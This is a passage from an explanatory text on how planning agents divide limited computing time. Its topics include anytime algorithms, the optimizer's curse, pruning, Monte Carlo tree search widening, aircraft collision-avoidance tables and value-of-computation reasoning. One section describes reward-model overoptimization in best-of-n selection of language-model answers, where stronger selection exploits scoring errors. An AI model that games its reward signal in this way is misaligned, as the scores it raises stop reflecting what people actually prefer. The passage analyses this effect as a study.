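Many planners gradually improve one plan instead of examining separate boxes. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, who introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in the late 1980s, described such planners by their performance profiles, which are curves showing the expected quality of an algorithm's answer after each amount of running time. A designer usually obtains a profile by running the algorithm on many sample problems and recording how good its answer is at each moment.

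With a profile $q(t)$ and a cost of delay $c$ per second, the agent should continue while the next moment of thinking adds more quality than it costs, and stop when

$$q'(t) = c$$

The difference between the two sides is the value of computation, the expected improvement in the choice minus the cost of the time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, give the example of a doctor who needs a diagnosis while the patient's condition gets worse. If the quality of the answer approaches 1 at a rate $k$, so that $q(t) = 1 - e^{-kt}$, the best time to stop is

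$$t^* = \frac{\ln(k/c)}{k}$$

The paper calculates the result for $k = 0.1$ and two costs of delay. The table adds the same two costs for a processor twice as fast. The last column is quality minus the total cost of delay, including the 0.01 seconds needed to calculate the stopping time.

| Processor | Cost per second | Thinking time | Quality of answer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 9.16 s | 0.6 | 0.23 |
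| Original | 0.08 | 2.23 s | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Twice as fast | 0.04 | 8.05 s | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Twice as fast | 0.08 | 4.58 s | 0.6 | 0.23 |

Doubling the penalty for delay cuts the original processor's thinking time by three quarters. At a penalty of 0.1 or more, the processor should act immediately on the answer it already has.

A faster processor makes the agent think for slightly less time when delay does little harm, but twice as long when delay does serious harm, because thinking was hardly worth the wait on the slower machine. A designer who buys faster hardware to make an agent react sooner may therefore find that an agent with a well-calibrated stopping rule uses the extra speed to improve its answer instead.

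The rule works if the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. If a planner produces nothing for three seconds and then an excellent plan, the curve's initial slope is zero, so an agent that looked only at the slope would stop immediately. Horvitz and Breese therefore compare several stopping points when the curve is irregular.

An average profile can also be wrong for a particular problem. The first plan may be nearly perfect in an empty corridor, while the planner may need much longer than average in a crowded one. The agent can allow for this by monitoring the quality of its current answer and revising the stopping time, though monitoring takes time too. In a system with several anytime algorithms, such as one that recognizes objects and another that plans a path, more time for one can leave less for the other. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996)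 surveys ways of controlling such combinations.

### Many options briefly or a few carefully

In practice, one evaluation often gives only a rough indication of an option's value, not the exact value assumed so far. For example, a hospital robot might simulate a manoeuvre using one guess about where a person will walk, and a different guess could change the result. If the robot has time for 100 simulations, it could run one for each of 100 manoeuvres, 50 for each of two, or something in between.

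*Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) studies this choice in a simple model. Each option has an unknown probability of success, and each test of it ends in success or failure. The agent must assign all its tests before seeing any results. It then chooses the option with the highest estimated probability of success.

If all success probabilities are equally likely beforehand, testing $M$ options $L$ times each leads to a choice whose average probability of success is

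$$U = 1 - \frac{\sum_{s=0}^{L}(s+1)^M}{(L+1)^M (L+2)}$$

For 100 tests, the formula gives these values:

| Options | Tests of each | Success probability of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.67 |

Testing 100 options once each is hardly better than testing two options 50 times each. About half of the 100 will succeed in their single test, and the agent has no way to tell which of those is best. If it tests only two, it learns a lot about each, but neither may be good.

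Moreno-Bote and colleagues found that an agent that can run up to about five tests should use each on a different option. With many tests, it should examine a number of options roughly equal to the square root of the number of tests. An agent with a processor 100 times as fast could then examine ten times as many options and test each ten times as often. Under the budget formula in the previous section, which assumes a fixed computing time per option, all the extra speed would go toward examining more options.

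The agent should test more options when most of them are bad. When most are good, it can concentrate on a few and find out which is excellent. In the paper's example of a poor environment, testing each option only once is best for up to about ten tests. Beyond that, the best number of options grows with the 0.64 power of the number of tests, so an agent with a hundred times as many tests should try about 19 times as many options, rather than ten times as many.

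An agent does not need to find the exact optimum. Splitting tests evenly by the square root rule, with one test per option when there are seven tests or fewer, lost at most about 10% of the reward compared with the best uneven split, and usually much less. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also tried a more flexible method that tests many options once and then uses the remaining tests on the most successful ones. The fixed square root rule did less than 9% worse than this method. A designer who needs predictable running times can therefore use a fixed split without losing much reward.

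These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. In *accumulator* models, where evidence about each option builds up gradually, the best number of options to examine does not keep falling as the budget shrinks. *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) reports that an agent with a small budget should examine exactly five options, however common good ones are. When the budget is large, the best number again grows more slowly than the budget.

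For plans with many steps, *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (2021) recommends examining only a few actions at each step so that the search can look far ahead. This matters especially for a robot that could enter a dead end, because a broad search of its next move may not look far enough ahead to detect it. Some evidence suggests that people adapt their searches similarly. According to *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, experiments show that people adjust how many options they examine to suit both their capacity and the share of good options, and come close to the best policy.

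All these models maximise average reward, which is a weak standard for safety. Ten simulations per manoeuvre may be ideal for choosing among ten manoeuvres, but ten runs without a collision do not show that a manoeuvre is safe. A manoeuvre with a 25% collision risk would still get through all ten about 6% of the time. Ruling out a risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 collision-free runs for a single manoeuvre, about three times the robot's whole budget. The robot needs some other basis for confidence, such as a fallback that its designers tested beforehand.

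### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An agent that takes the option with the highest score tends to select options whose scores are too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper of that name. It happens even if the evaluation is right on average for every option, because an option that is overrated by chance is more likely to have the highest score.

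Suppose the true values again have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each evaluation adds an independent, normally distributed error with a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2. The highest-scoring of 30 options has an expected score of $2.04 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.89$. Half of the variance in the scores comes from error, so that option's expected true value is half its expected score, or 1.44.

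The curse gets worse as the agent examines more options, because it overestimates its choice by more, but the choice still improves. On average, the best-looking of 10 options appears to be worth 2.18 but is actually worth 1.09. With 1,000 options, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each score towards the average before comparing options, and to adjust unreliable scores more. In general, an option with score $S$ has the expected value

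$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,S$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of the true values, $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the errors, and the average true value is 0. If all errors have the same variance, this leaves the order of the options unchanged. It can reverse the order if the agent has examined some more carefully than others. A quick evaluation with an error variance of 3 might give one option a score of 3, while a careful evaluation with an error variance of 1/3 gives another a score of 2. After the adjustment, the first is worth 0.75 and the second 1.5.

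The adjustment also matters when the agent compares a new option with a fallback of known value. If the fallback is worth 2, an agent that takes scores literally will abandon it for the best-looking of 30 options, which appears to be worth 2.89, and will lose 0.56 on average.

A related weakness of Weitzman's rule is that it assumes examining an option reveals its true value. An option's reservation value depends only on how good the option might be, because an agent that discovers a bad outcome can choose something else. But if the evaluation can mistake a disaster for a success, the bad outcomes matter too, and the rule gives priority to risky options for which such a mistake is harmful.

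### When more options make the choice worse

Examining more options stops helping if the agent has to evaluate each one less carefully, and it can do harm if the evaluation occasionally goes badly wrong. The table shows the true value of the chosen option in both cases. In the first, the agent has a fixed amount of time, and the error variance is proportional to the number of options, reaching 1 when there are 30. In the second, the evaluation is perfect for 99% of options, but a fault in the simulator gives the other 1% an enormous score, although they are only average.

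| Options examined | No errors | Error variance always 1 | Fixed total time | 1% with an enormous false score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

With a fixed total time, the best number of options to examine is about 25, though anything from 20 to 30 gives almost the same result. With the faulty simulator, the best number is a little over 20. An agent that examines 1,000 options almost certainly finds one that triggers the fault and chooses it, so it does no better than picking at random, and worse if the fault favours harmful options.

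Extra speed fixes the first problem because the agent can evaluate each option more accurately, but it can worsen the second. A designer who tests an agent on a slow processor, where it examines 30 options, may see no sign of the second problem and then install a faster processor that lets the agent examine 1,000.

The danger increases further if the method that generates options also learns from the scores. Random draws encounter the fault once in a hundred times, but a search that keeps modifying its highest-scoring options will move towards the fault as soon as it comes near. Limiting the number of options then offers much less protection, because a few can be enough to reach the fault.

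### Choosing among a language model's answers

Best-of-$n$ selection applies the same idea to language models. The model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. The reward model has usually learned to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions contain errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of these errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge thousands of answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained other reward models to imitate it and used those to select answers. As selection became stronger, the imitating models' scores kept rising, while the original model's scores rose more slowly and could eventually fall.

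Their measure of the strength of selection, $d$, is the square root of a standard statistical distance between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-$n$ selection,

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

and the improvement in the original score followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The first term is the benefit of selection and the second is the damage from selecting errors. The improvement peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and disappears at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows so slowly with $n$, this can take a long time. If the peak were at 10 answers, the formula would put the point at which the whole improvement is lost at about 740. Larger reward models and more training data allowed more selection before the damage outweighed the benefit.

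More recent work has tried to reduce the computing time that selection takes. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each new answer as one of Weitzman's boxes. The system stops when its best score is high enough that another answer isn't worth the computing time, rather than always writing a fixed number of answers.

Weitzman's agent knows the distribution of values, but a language model's scores vary greatly from one prompt to another, so the system has to estimate the distribution from the answers it has already written. In Kalayci and colleagues' method, the system makes an optimistic estimate of the acceptance level and stops only when its best score exceeds it, so it continues when the estimate is uncertain. They also rescale the scores relative to the score that only 1% of answers to the same prompt would exceed.

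On two collections of prompts and with several combinations of models, this method achieved the same average score as fixed best-of-$n$ selection with 15–35% fewer answers, which is useful for an agent that has to respond quickly. However, it does not make the scores more trustworthy. Kalayci and colleagues measure quality by the reward model's score, and a very high score is just as likely to result from a scoring error whether the system found the answer after 20 attempts or 100.

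### False passes

Safety checks also become less reliable as the number of options grows. Suppose a check wrongly passes 1% of unsafe options. If the agent checks 100 unsafe options, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%$$

When safe options are rare, an agent usually needs a large candidate set, and a larger share of the options that pass its safety check are dangerous. If only 1% of options are safe, the agent needs 299 to be 95% sure of including a safe one. On average, three of these are safe and 296 are unsafe. A check that wrongly passes 1% of unsafe options will pass about three of them, so even if it also passes every safe option, about half of those that pass are dangerous. If half of all options were safe, only about 1% of those that pass would be dangerous.

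The effect of wrongly passing an unsafe option depends on how the agent chooses among the options that pass. If it chooses at random, an occasional false pass among many safe options will rarely matter. But agents usually choose the fastest or cheapest option, and what makes an option unsafe often also makes it attractive. For example, a path that runs very close to a person is shorter than one that leaves more room. If one such path wrongly passes along with 50 safe ones, the robot may well take it.

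The more options an agent considers, the stricter its safety check must be to keep the total risk constant. For a 1% chance of any false pass among 100 unsafe options, the check can wrongly pass only about one in 10,000. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 unsafe test cases with no false passes. A designer who cannot run that many tests could have the agent generate fewer options, but the agent would then sometimes find no safe option and have to use its fallback.

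A second check could achieve the same reduction with less computing time, because the agent needs to run it only on the few options that pass the first. If the second check also passes 1% of unsafe options and its errors are independent of the first check's errors, only one unsafe option in 10,000 will pass both. But independence is hard to achieve. If both checks use the same simulator and it leaves out a person behind a door, both will pass a path that hits that person.

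## Generating options and discarding them early

The calculations in the previous section mostly treated the candidate set as a random draw from everything the agent could do. A designer can improve on that by having the agent generate promising options first, or by having it prune, dropping poor options before fully evaluating them. These methods can save as much time as switching to a processor hundreds of times as fast, but in most cases the agent risks losing its best option, or its only safe one, without noticing.

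### Pruning that cannot change the answer

Alpha-beta pruning, which dates from the 1950s, carries no such risk. It suits an agent that plans against an opponent. Suppose a chess program has examined move A and found that the opponent's best reply leaves the program with a score of 3. The first reply it examines to move B leaves it with a score of 1. The opponent could always choose that reply, so B is worth at most 1, and the program can drop it without examining the other replies.

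With $b$ moves in each position and a search $d$ moves deep, a full search evaluates $b^d$ final positions. Alpha-beta evaluates at least

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

a best case that Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed in 1975. With 35 moves and a depth of four, the number falls from 1,500,625 to 2,449. A full search would need a processor about 600 times as fast to finish in the same time. Put differently, the program can look about twice as far ahead.

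The program evaluates the minimum number of positions only if it examines the best moves first. It saves nothing if it examines them in the worst order, and an early estimate from simulations is that it evaluates roughly 28,000 positions in random order. Chess programs find a good order by running shallower searches first and using the ranking from each search to order the moves in the next.

Most robots have no opponent, but similar reasoning works if the agent knows the limits of what it can gain or lose. A robot that has found a 35-second route can drop any partial route that already takes 40 seconds, since later steps can't reduce the total time. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent needs an upper limit on their value. If values run from 0 to 10 and an option has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 2, the option is worth at most $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$. An agent that already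 has an option worth 7 can drop this one without evaluating its other outcome.

The guarantee is only that the program picks a move as good as the one a full search would find, given the same depth and the same method of scoring positions. A search four moves deep still misses a trap on the fifth move.

### Pruning that can change the answer

Beam search builds plans one step at a time and keeps only the best few partial plans after each step. With ten actions, eight steps and a beam of 100 plans, it generates 6,110 partial plans, while full enumeration generates 100 million complete plans. A ninth step adds 1,000 partial plans to the beam search.

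An agent that discards options early loses plans that start badly but end well. If a long wall stands between a robot and its goal, the robot has to move away from the goal to get round it. A beam search that scores partial plans by their distance from the goal may drop every such route in the first few steps and fill all 100 places with routes that end at the wall. A wider beam helps little if the extra places go to similar routes. Reserving some places for plans that head in other directions works better, as does scoring plans by an estimate of the remaining travel time that takes known walls into account.

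Chess programs search the few moves they rank highest to full depth and search the less promising ones to a smaller depth instead of discarding them. If a lower-ranked move scores surprisingly well, they search it again to full depth. This gives the program a chance to correct a ranking that was too low, though it can still miss a sacrifice whose benefit appears only after many moves.

Hand-written rules can also discard options early. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft carry worldwide, issues advisories telling pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses an advisory in two steps. TCAS first projects one standard climb and one standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to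 respond. It picks the direction that gives the greater vertical separation and drops all the advisories in the other direction. It then projects the remaining advisories and picks the gentlest that keeps the required distance. In an example with a required separation of 400 feet, four downward advisories remain after the first step, so TCAS makes six projections in total before choosing a descent at 1,500 feet per minute.

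According to earlier modelling that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow it. But the first step relies on a single prediction for each direction. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS advised one crew to climb, but the pilot followed an air traffic controller's instructions to descend. The other crew also descended, following its TCAS advisory. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that reversing the second crew's advisory to a climb would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. A later modification dealt with this situation. An agent that discards options based on a prediction should be able to restore them when the prediction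 fails.

### Adding options as time allows

An agent that does not know how long it has can start with a few options and add more as it goes. Many planners use Monte Carlo tree search, which runs repeated simulations from the present situation, favouring actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. The usual rule always prefers an action it has never tried. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) points out that an agent choosing from infinitely many steering angles will therefore never try the same one twice.

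Progressive widening solves this by limiting the number of actions. After $n$ simulations have passed through a situation, the agent may consider at most

$$k = \lceil C n^{\alpha} \rceil$$

actions there, where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the designer chooses, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $C = 2$, the limits are:

| Simulations | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.75$ |
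|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 100 | 7 | 20 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 64 | 356 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the number of options grows with the square root of the number of simulations, as Moreno-Bote and colleagues recommend for large budgets. After 100 simulations there are 20 options, with an average of five simulations each, and after 10,000 there are 200 options, with an average of 50 each.

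The order in which options join the set can determine whether the agent ever considers a good one. If the only good manoeuvre is 30th in line, the agent needs 211 simulations before it can consider it, so an agent with time for only 100 never will. The 2017 paper reports that widening was especially effective when the agent tried a set of preferred actions first. The simplest planners add new actions at random. *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes this for cars and mentions more advanced planners that use information about the situation to add actions in promising areas.

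A second weakness is shallow lookahead. *Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) notes that common settings make the tree branch very quickly, producing many short branches near the start. With the numbers above, 100 simulations spread evenly over 20 first actions give each one five simulations, and the limit at that point is five second actions. Each two-step plan then gets a single simulation, and the tree goes no deeper. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the same 100 simulations reach about one step further. For a robot that could enter a dead end, a small $\alpha$ with a good ordering of actions is probably safer than a large $\alpha$ with a random ordering.

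### Learning which options to propose

A planner can also learn from experience which actions are worth proposing. MuZero, a DeepMind program known for its strength at Go and chess, learns a model of its environment and uses it for tree search, but the standard version has to list every possible action at each step. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions from a policy and searches only among those. The policy is a neural network that gives each action a probability, and it learns from the results of earlier searches.

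Suppose there are 1,000 actions and the agent makes 20 independent draws. If every action is equally likely, the best one is among those drawn only 2% of the time. If training has raised its probability from 0.1% to 5%, it is among them 64% of the time. To reach 64% with equally likely actions, the agent would need about 1,000 draws.

The policy can also lower the probability of considering the right action. In a situation unlike any in training, it might give that action a probability of 0.01%, and 20 draws would then include it 0.2% of the time, a tenth as often as random guessing. Further training may not correct this, because the policy learns from the searches, and a search cannot evaluate an action that the policy never proposes. A designer can add a few random draws, but with 1,000 possible actions, four such draws would include the right one only 0.4% of the time. Always including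 a few fixed escape manoeuvres, such as hard braking, is likely to help more.

Drawing the same action more than once also wastes time. If the policy gives one action a probability of 50%, that action takes up about 10 of the 20 draws. Gumbel MuZero, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, avoids this by drawing without replacement, so 20 draws give 20 different actions. It then divides its simulations among these actions in rounds, dropping the weaker half after each round.

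Proposals are even more useful when several agents plan together, because their numbers of possible actions multiply. Five robots with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. *Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (2024) builds on Sampled MuZero for such problems. By 2026, MuZero belonged to a larger family of systems that plan with learned models, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). These systems usually handle large action spaces by sampling actions.

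### Candidate paths for a car

Planners for self-driving cars often generate candidates from a layout that a designer has fixed. A common type, the Frenet planner, measures positions along and across the lane. It picks end points that differ in position across the lane, speed and time to reach them, then joins the car's present state to each with a smooth curve. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on simulated traffic, lists several variants, including a standard one with 10 positions, 5 speeds and 3 times (150 candidates) and a fast one with 5, 3 and 2 (30 candidates).

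At 5 ms per evaluation, the standard set takes 0.75 seconds and the fast set 0.15. In the earlier braking example, the car had 1.33 seconds at 20 m/s and 0.32 seconds at 25 m/s, so only the fast set would finish in time at the higher speed. But the fast set's positions are farther apart, so it can miss narrow gaps. Suppose the positions cover a width of 4 m and the car has to pass through a gap that leaves it 0.6 m of leeway. Ten evenly spaced positions are 44 cm apart, so at least one always fits. Five are 1 m apart, and all of them miss the gap about 40% of the time.

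Traffic rules can make suitable paths even rarer. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) compares a sampling planner with a method that repairs rule-breaking paths. In one example, the sampling planner found a compliant path only after increasing its candidates to 5,508. At 5 ms each, that would take over 27 seconds. The repair method took less than 200 ms in each of three examples, and its running time varied far less than the sampling planner's over 150 scenarios. The comparison comes from the developers of the repair method, but any planner that samples from a grid can find a solution only if the grid is fine enough to contain one.

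*Waypoints Matter* (2026) therefore judges layouts mainly by how reliably they produce at least one valid path, which makes up 70% of the overall score. The number of valid candidates counts for 20%, their length for 8% and their diversity for 2%. The paper gives reliability the most weight because a layout that often produces no valid path is unsafe, however good its candidates are at other times. This is convincing, but the low weight for diversity is harder to accept, since one unexpected cyclist can block twenty nearly identical paths. A reliability test would reveal this problem only if its scenarios included such a cyclist.

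### Doing the work in advance

If the agent's possible situations are few enough to list, a designer can work out the best action for each beforehand. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, does this with a table that gives the expected cost of each option in every situation. The options are 16 advisories plus "clear of conflict", according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

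For vertical advisories, a situation consists of the difference in height, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. The designers limit each quantity to a set of values and assign a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each situation one time step earlier, it averages the penalties of the situations that could follow each advisory, weighted by their probability. It stores the results, then moves back another step. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that this takes about 10 minutes on one processor of a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 MB. As with the robot on a grid, the computer evaluates each situation only once, even though there are more possible flight paths than particles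 in the universe.

In flight, ACAS X estimates the situation every second. Its sensors are imperfect, so it gives several possible situations $s$ a probability $b(s)$ each and chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the cost in the table. If the other aircraft is above with a probability of 70%, and climbing would cost 100 in that case and 5 otherwise, the expected cost of climbing is 71.5. If descending would cost 5 and 40, its expected cost is 15.5, and ACAS X advises a descent. This takes very little computing time, and no advisory drops out for lack of it.

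In simulations, ACAS X had about 46% fewer near collisions than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts overall. But when aircraft approached parallel runways, it issued 38% more advisories. The designers had not modelled this procedure, because it carries little risk unless someone makes a mistake. Computing decisions during design allows far more time than computing them in flight, but the designers still have to anticipate the situations that aircraft will encounter.

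The other limit is memory, because every added quantity multiplies the size of the table. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, also advises turns, and its table for turn advice originally took hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Lopez and colleagues report in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that removing situations where the costs changed smoothly reduced the table 180-fold, to just over 2 GB. They then trained a neural network to imitate the table in a thousandth of the space. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network did slightly better than the table.

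Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. They compared five networks from a widely used set with the tables they imitate. The networks gave the same advice as the tables in 92–99% of situations that needed no manoeuvre, but in only 57–70% of those that did. The two studies' results are compatible because the networks were different, a gentle left turn in place of a sharp one counts as a mismatch but may still avoid the collision, and some situations occur more often in flight than others. Still, average performance is a poor guide here, because most situations need no manoeuvre.

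Boniol and colleagues' own method merges identical parts of a table and reproduces the table's advice exactly. It shrinks each 944 MB table to less than 3 MB and cuts the average lookup time on a desktop computer from 123 microseconds to 0.45. To do this, it keeps only the best advisory for each situation and drops the costs, so it cannot form the weighted average above or combine the costs of two intruders.

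A table that included a second intruder would be too large to be practical. With the steps that ACAS Xu uses, adding the second aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed would multiply the number of situations by about 750,000, and each 944 MB table would grow to roughly 700 terabytes. ACAS X instead looks up each intruder separately and picks the advisory with the best worst-case result. Katz and colleagues show that, with this method, when intruders are equally far away to the left and right, both turns can look equally bad and the system advises no manoeuvre.

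### A cheap check before a costly one

Most agents face situations too varied to list in a table, so they have to check their options on the spot. They can still save time by running a quick, rough check on every option, then a slow, careful one on only those that pass.

Suppose a robot has 200 options and 120 ms. Its full check takes 5 ms, so on its own it covers 24 options. A rough filter, such as a test of whether a straight line to the target point crosses a known obstacle, takes 0.1 ms and removes 90%. Filtering all 200 options takes 20 ms, and the full check of the remaining 20 takes 100 ms. In general, a filter that takes $c_1$ and passes a share $s$ of $N$ options to a full check that takes $c_2$ needs a total time of

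$$N(c_1 + s\,c_2)$$

which here is $200 \times (0.1 + 0.1 \times 5) = 120$ ms.

If only one of the 200 options is safe, a robot that runs the full check on 24 random options misses it 88% of the time. With the filter, the robot misses the safe option only when the filter wrongly drops it. If that happens 5% of the time, the miss rate falls from 88% to 5%. The table adds a looser and a stricter filter with assumed error rates. In the last column, the full check is assumed to be reliable.

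| Filter | Wrongly drops the safe option | Options left | Full checks in 120 ms | Safe option missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 24 | 88% |
| Removes 80% | 1% | 40 | 20 | 51% |
| Removes 90% | 5% | 20 | 20 | 5% |
| Removes 95% | 15% | 10 | 10 | 15% |

The looser filter wrongly discards fewer options but leaves more than the robot can check, while the stricter one leaves so few that the robot finishes with time unused. The best choice is usually the loosest filter that leaves no more options than the robot can check in full, and which filter that is depends on the scene. If a crowd makes each full check take 16.5 ms, the robot can check only 6 of the 20 remaining options and misses the safe one about 72% of the time. A stricter filter would then work better, as would dividing the time sensibly among the remaining options.

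The 5% is also an average. A filter that removes every path within half a metre of a wall may make almost no mistakes in ordinary corridors. But when a trolley blocks the middle and the only safe path runs along the wall, the filter removes that path every time. A designer should therefore measure the filter's errors separately for situations with few safe options.

### Safety before usefulness, or after

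An agent could run the full safety check on every option and choose the most useful one that passes. Or it could rank the options by usefulness first, check them in that order and take the first that passes. Given enough time, both methods choose the same option, because the first to pass is the most useful safe one. The second method is usually much faster. If half of the 200 options are safe, and safety is unrelated to rank, it needs about two full checks, or 10 ms, whereas checking all the options takes a second.

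But the most useful options are often the least safe. Suppose that only the 40 slowest options are safe. An agent that starts with the fastest has to reject 160 options first, which takes 0.8 seconds. After 120 ms, it has checked 24 and found no safe option. If it had checked 24 in random order, it would have had a more than 99% chance of finding a safe one, though probably not the best.

It is better to run the fast safety filter on every option, rank the survivors by usefulness, and then run the full check from the top down. *RACP* (2024), a planner for self-driving cars, does the first part of this by discarding invalid paths and then choosing the best-scoring path from the rest. In the example with 20 survivors, if half are safe, the robot needs about 20 ms for the filter and 10 ms for two full checks. If the useful survivors keep failing, it can still check all 20 within 120 ms. The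 same order suits ethical checks, and people may do something similar, since immoral options often don't occur to them.

Some planners subtract a penalty for collisions from an option's score instead of using a separate safety filter. The Frenet planners in *SPACeR* work this way, and the most cautious variant sets the penalty at 5,000. If the penalty is small, a large enough gain in speed or comfort can outweigh a collision, which is hard to defend. A very large penalty works much like a filter unless every option leads to a collision. In that case, a filter rejects every option, while a penalty that rises with impact speed still lets the planner choose the mildest collision. A designer can combine the two by applying the filter first and ranking the rejected options by expected harm only if none pass and no fallback is available.

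## Deciding which option to think about next

In most of the methods so far, the designer decides in advance how the agent will divide its time, for example between filtering every option and fully checking those that pass. An agent can often do better by using its results as they come in. After a few simulations, some options look hopeless and two or three look almost equally good, so another simulation will be more useful for some options than for others. Choosing which option to simulate next is a form of metareasoning.

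### The value of a computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a general method in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, describe the basic idea: at every moment an agent must deliberate or act, and it decides by comparing the expected values of the two. For a single computation $c$, the value of computation is then the expected value of the option the agent would choose afterwards, minus the value of the option it would choose now, minus the cost of the delay:

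$$\text{VOC}(c) = E\left[\max_a m'_a\right] - \max_a m_a - \lambda\tau$$

Here $m_a$ is the agent's current estimate for option $a$, $m'_a$ is its estimate after $c$, $\tau$ is the time $c$ takes, and $\lambda$ is the value lost per second.

Suppose a robot has three options. It knows that A is worth 10. It estimates that B is worth 8, but a closer look will show that B is worth either 4 or 12, with equal probability. It estimates that C is worth 9, give or take 0.5.

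If the robot acts now, it takes A and gets 10. If it examines B first, it will take B in half of cases and get 12, and otherwise take A and get 10, for an average of 11. That is a gain of 1, but the delay reduces the payoff by 0.4, so the value of the computation is 0.6 and the robot should do it. Examining C gains nothing, even though C has a higher estimate than B, because C is worth at most 9.5 and the robot would still choose A.

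Examining the current favourite can also be worthwhile, but only if the result could drop it below the runner-up. If A were worth either 7 or 13, the robot would keep A if it learned the value was 13 and switch to C if it learned the value was 7. Its choice would again be worth 11 on average.

The expected value of a computation, before any deduction for the time it takes, can't be negative. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) explains that the agent can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. But this assumes that the agent's beliefs about its computations are right. If the simulator sometimes gives enormous false scores, as in the earlier example, more computation can make the choice worse.

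Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to what to compute. For example, a hospital robot may not know which of two corridors is faster. Each is equally likely to be, but the difference is only one second. The robot also plans to use a lift, which has a 5% chance of being out of order. If it is, the trip will take 60 seconds longer than if the robot had taken the ramp. Checking the corridors provides one bit of information and saves half a second on average, while checking the lift provides only 0.29 bits but saves an average of three seconds. Tuisov proves that an agent that always seeks the most information can get an arbitrarily small fraction of the available gain.

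Ranking computations by their gain per second can also fail. If the agent has three seconds left, a one-second computation that gains 1 gains more per second than a three-second computation that gains 2. But if nothing else fits into the remaining two seconds, the agent should choose the slower one.

### Looking more than one computation ahead

Calculating the full value of a computation requires considering everything the agent might compute afterwards. To avoid this, Russell and Wefald usually assume that the agent will act immediately after the next computation. This one-step, or "myopic", assumption makes the calculation much easier, but it can make the agent stop computing too early.

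*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) models an agent choosing between two options. The agent knows that one succeeds 70% of the time. The other is new, and its success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every rate equally likely, so the agent estimates it at 50%. A successful simulation of the new option would raise that estimate to 67%, which is still below 70%. Because no single simulation can change the choice, an agent that looks only one step ahead takes the known option without running any simulations.

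But two successful simulations would raise the estimate to 75%. The table shows the agent's average gain from a fixed number of simulations of the new option, if a success adds 1 to the agent's score and each simulation subtracts 0.001.

| Simulations | Average gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
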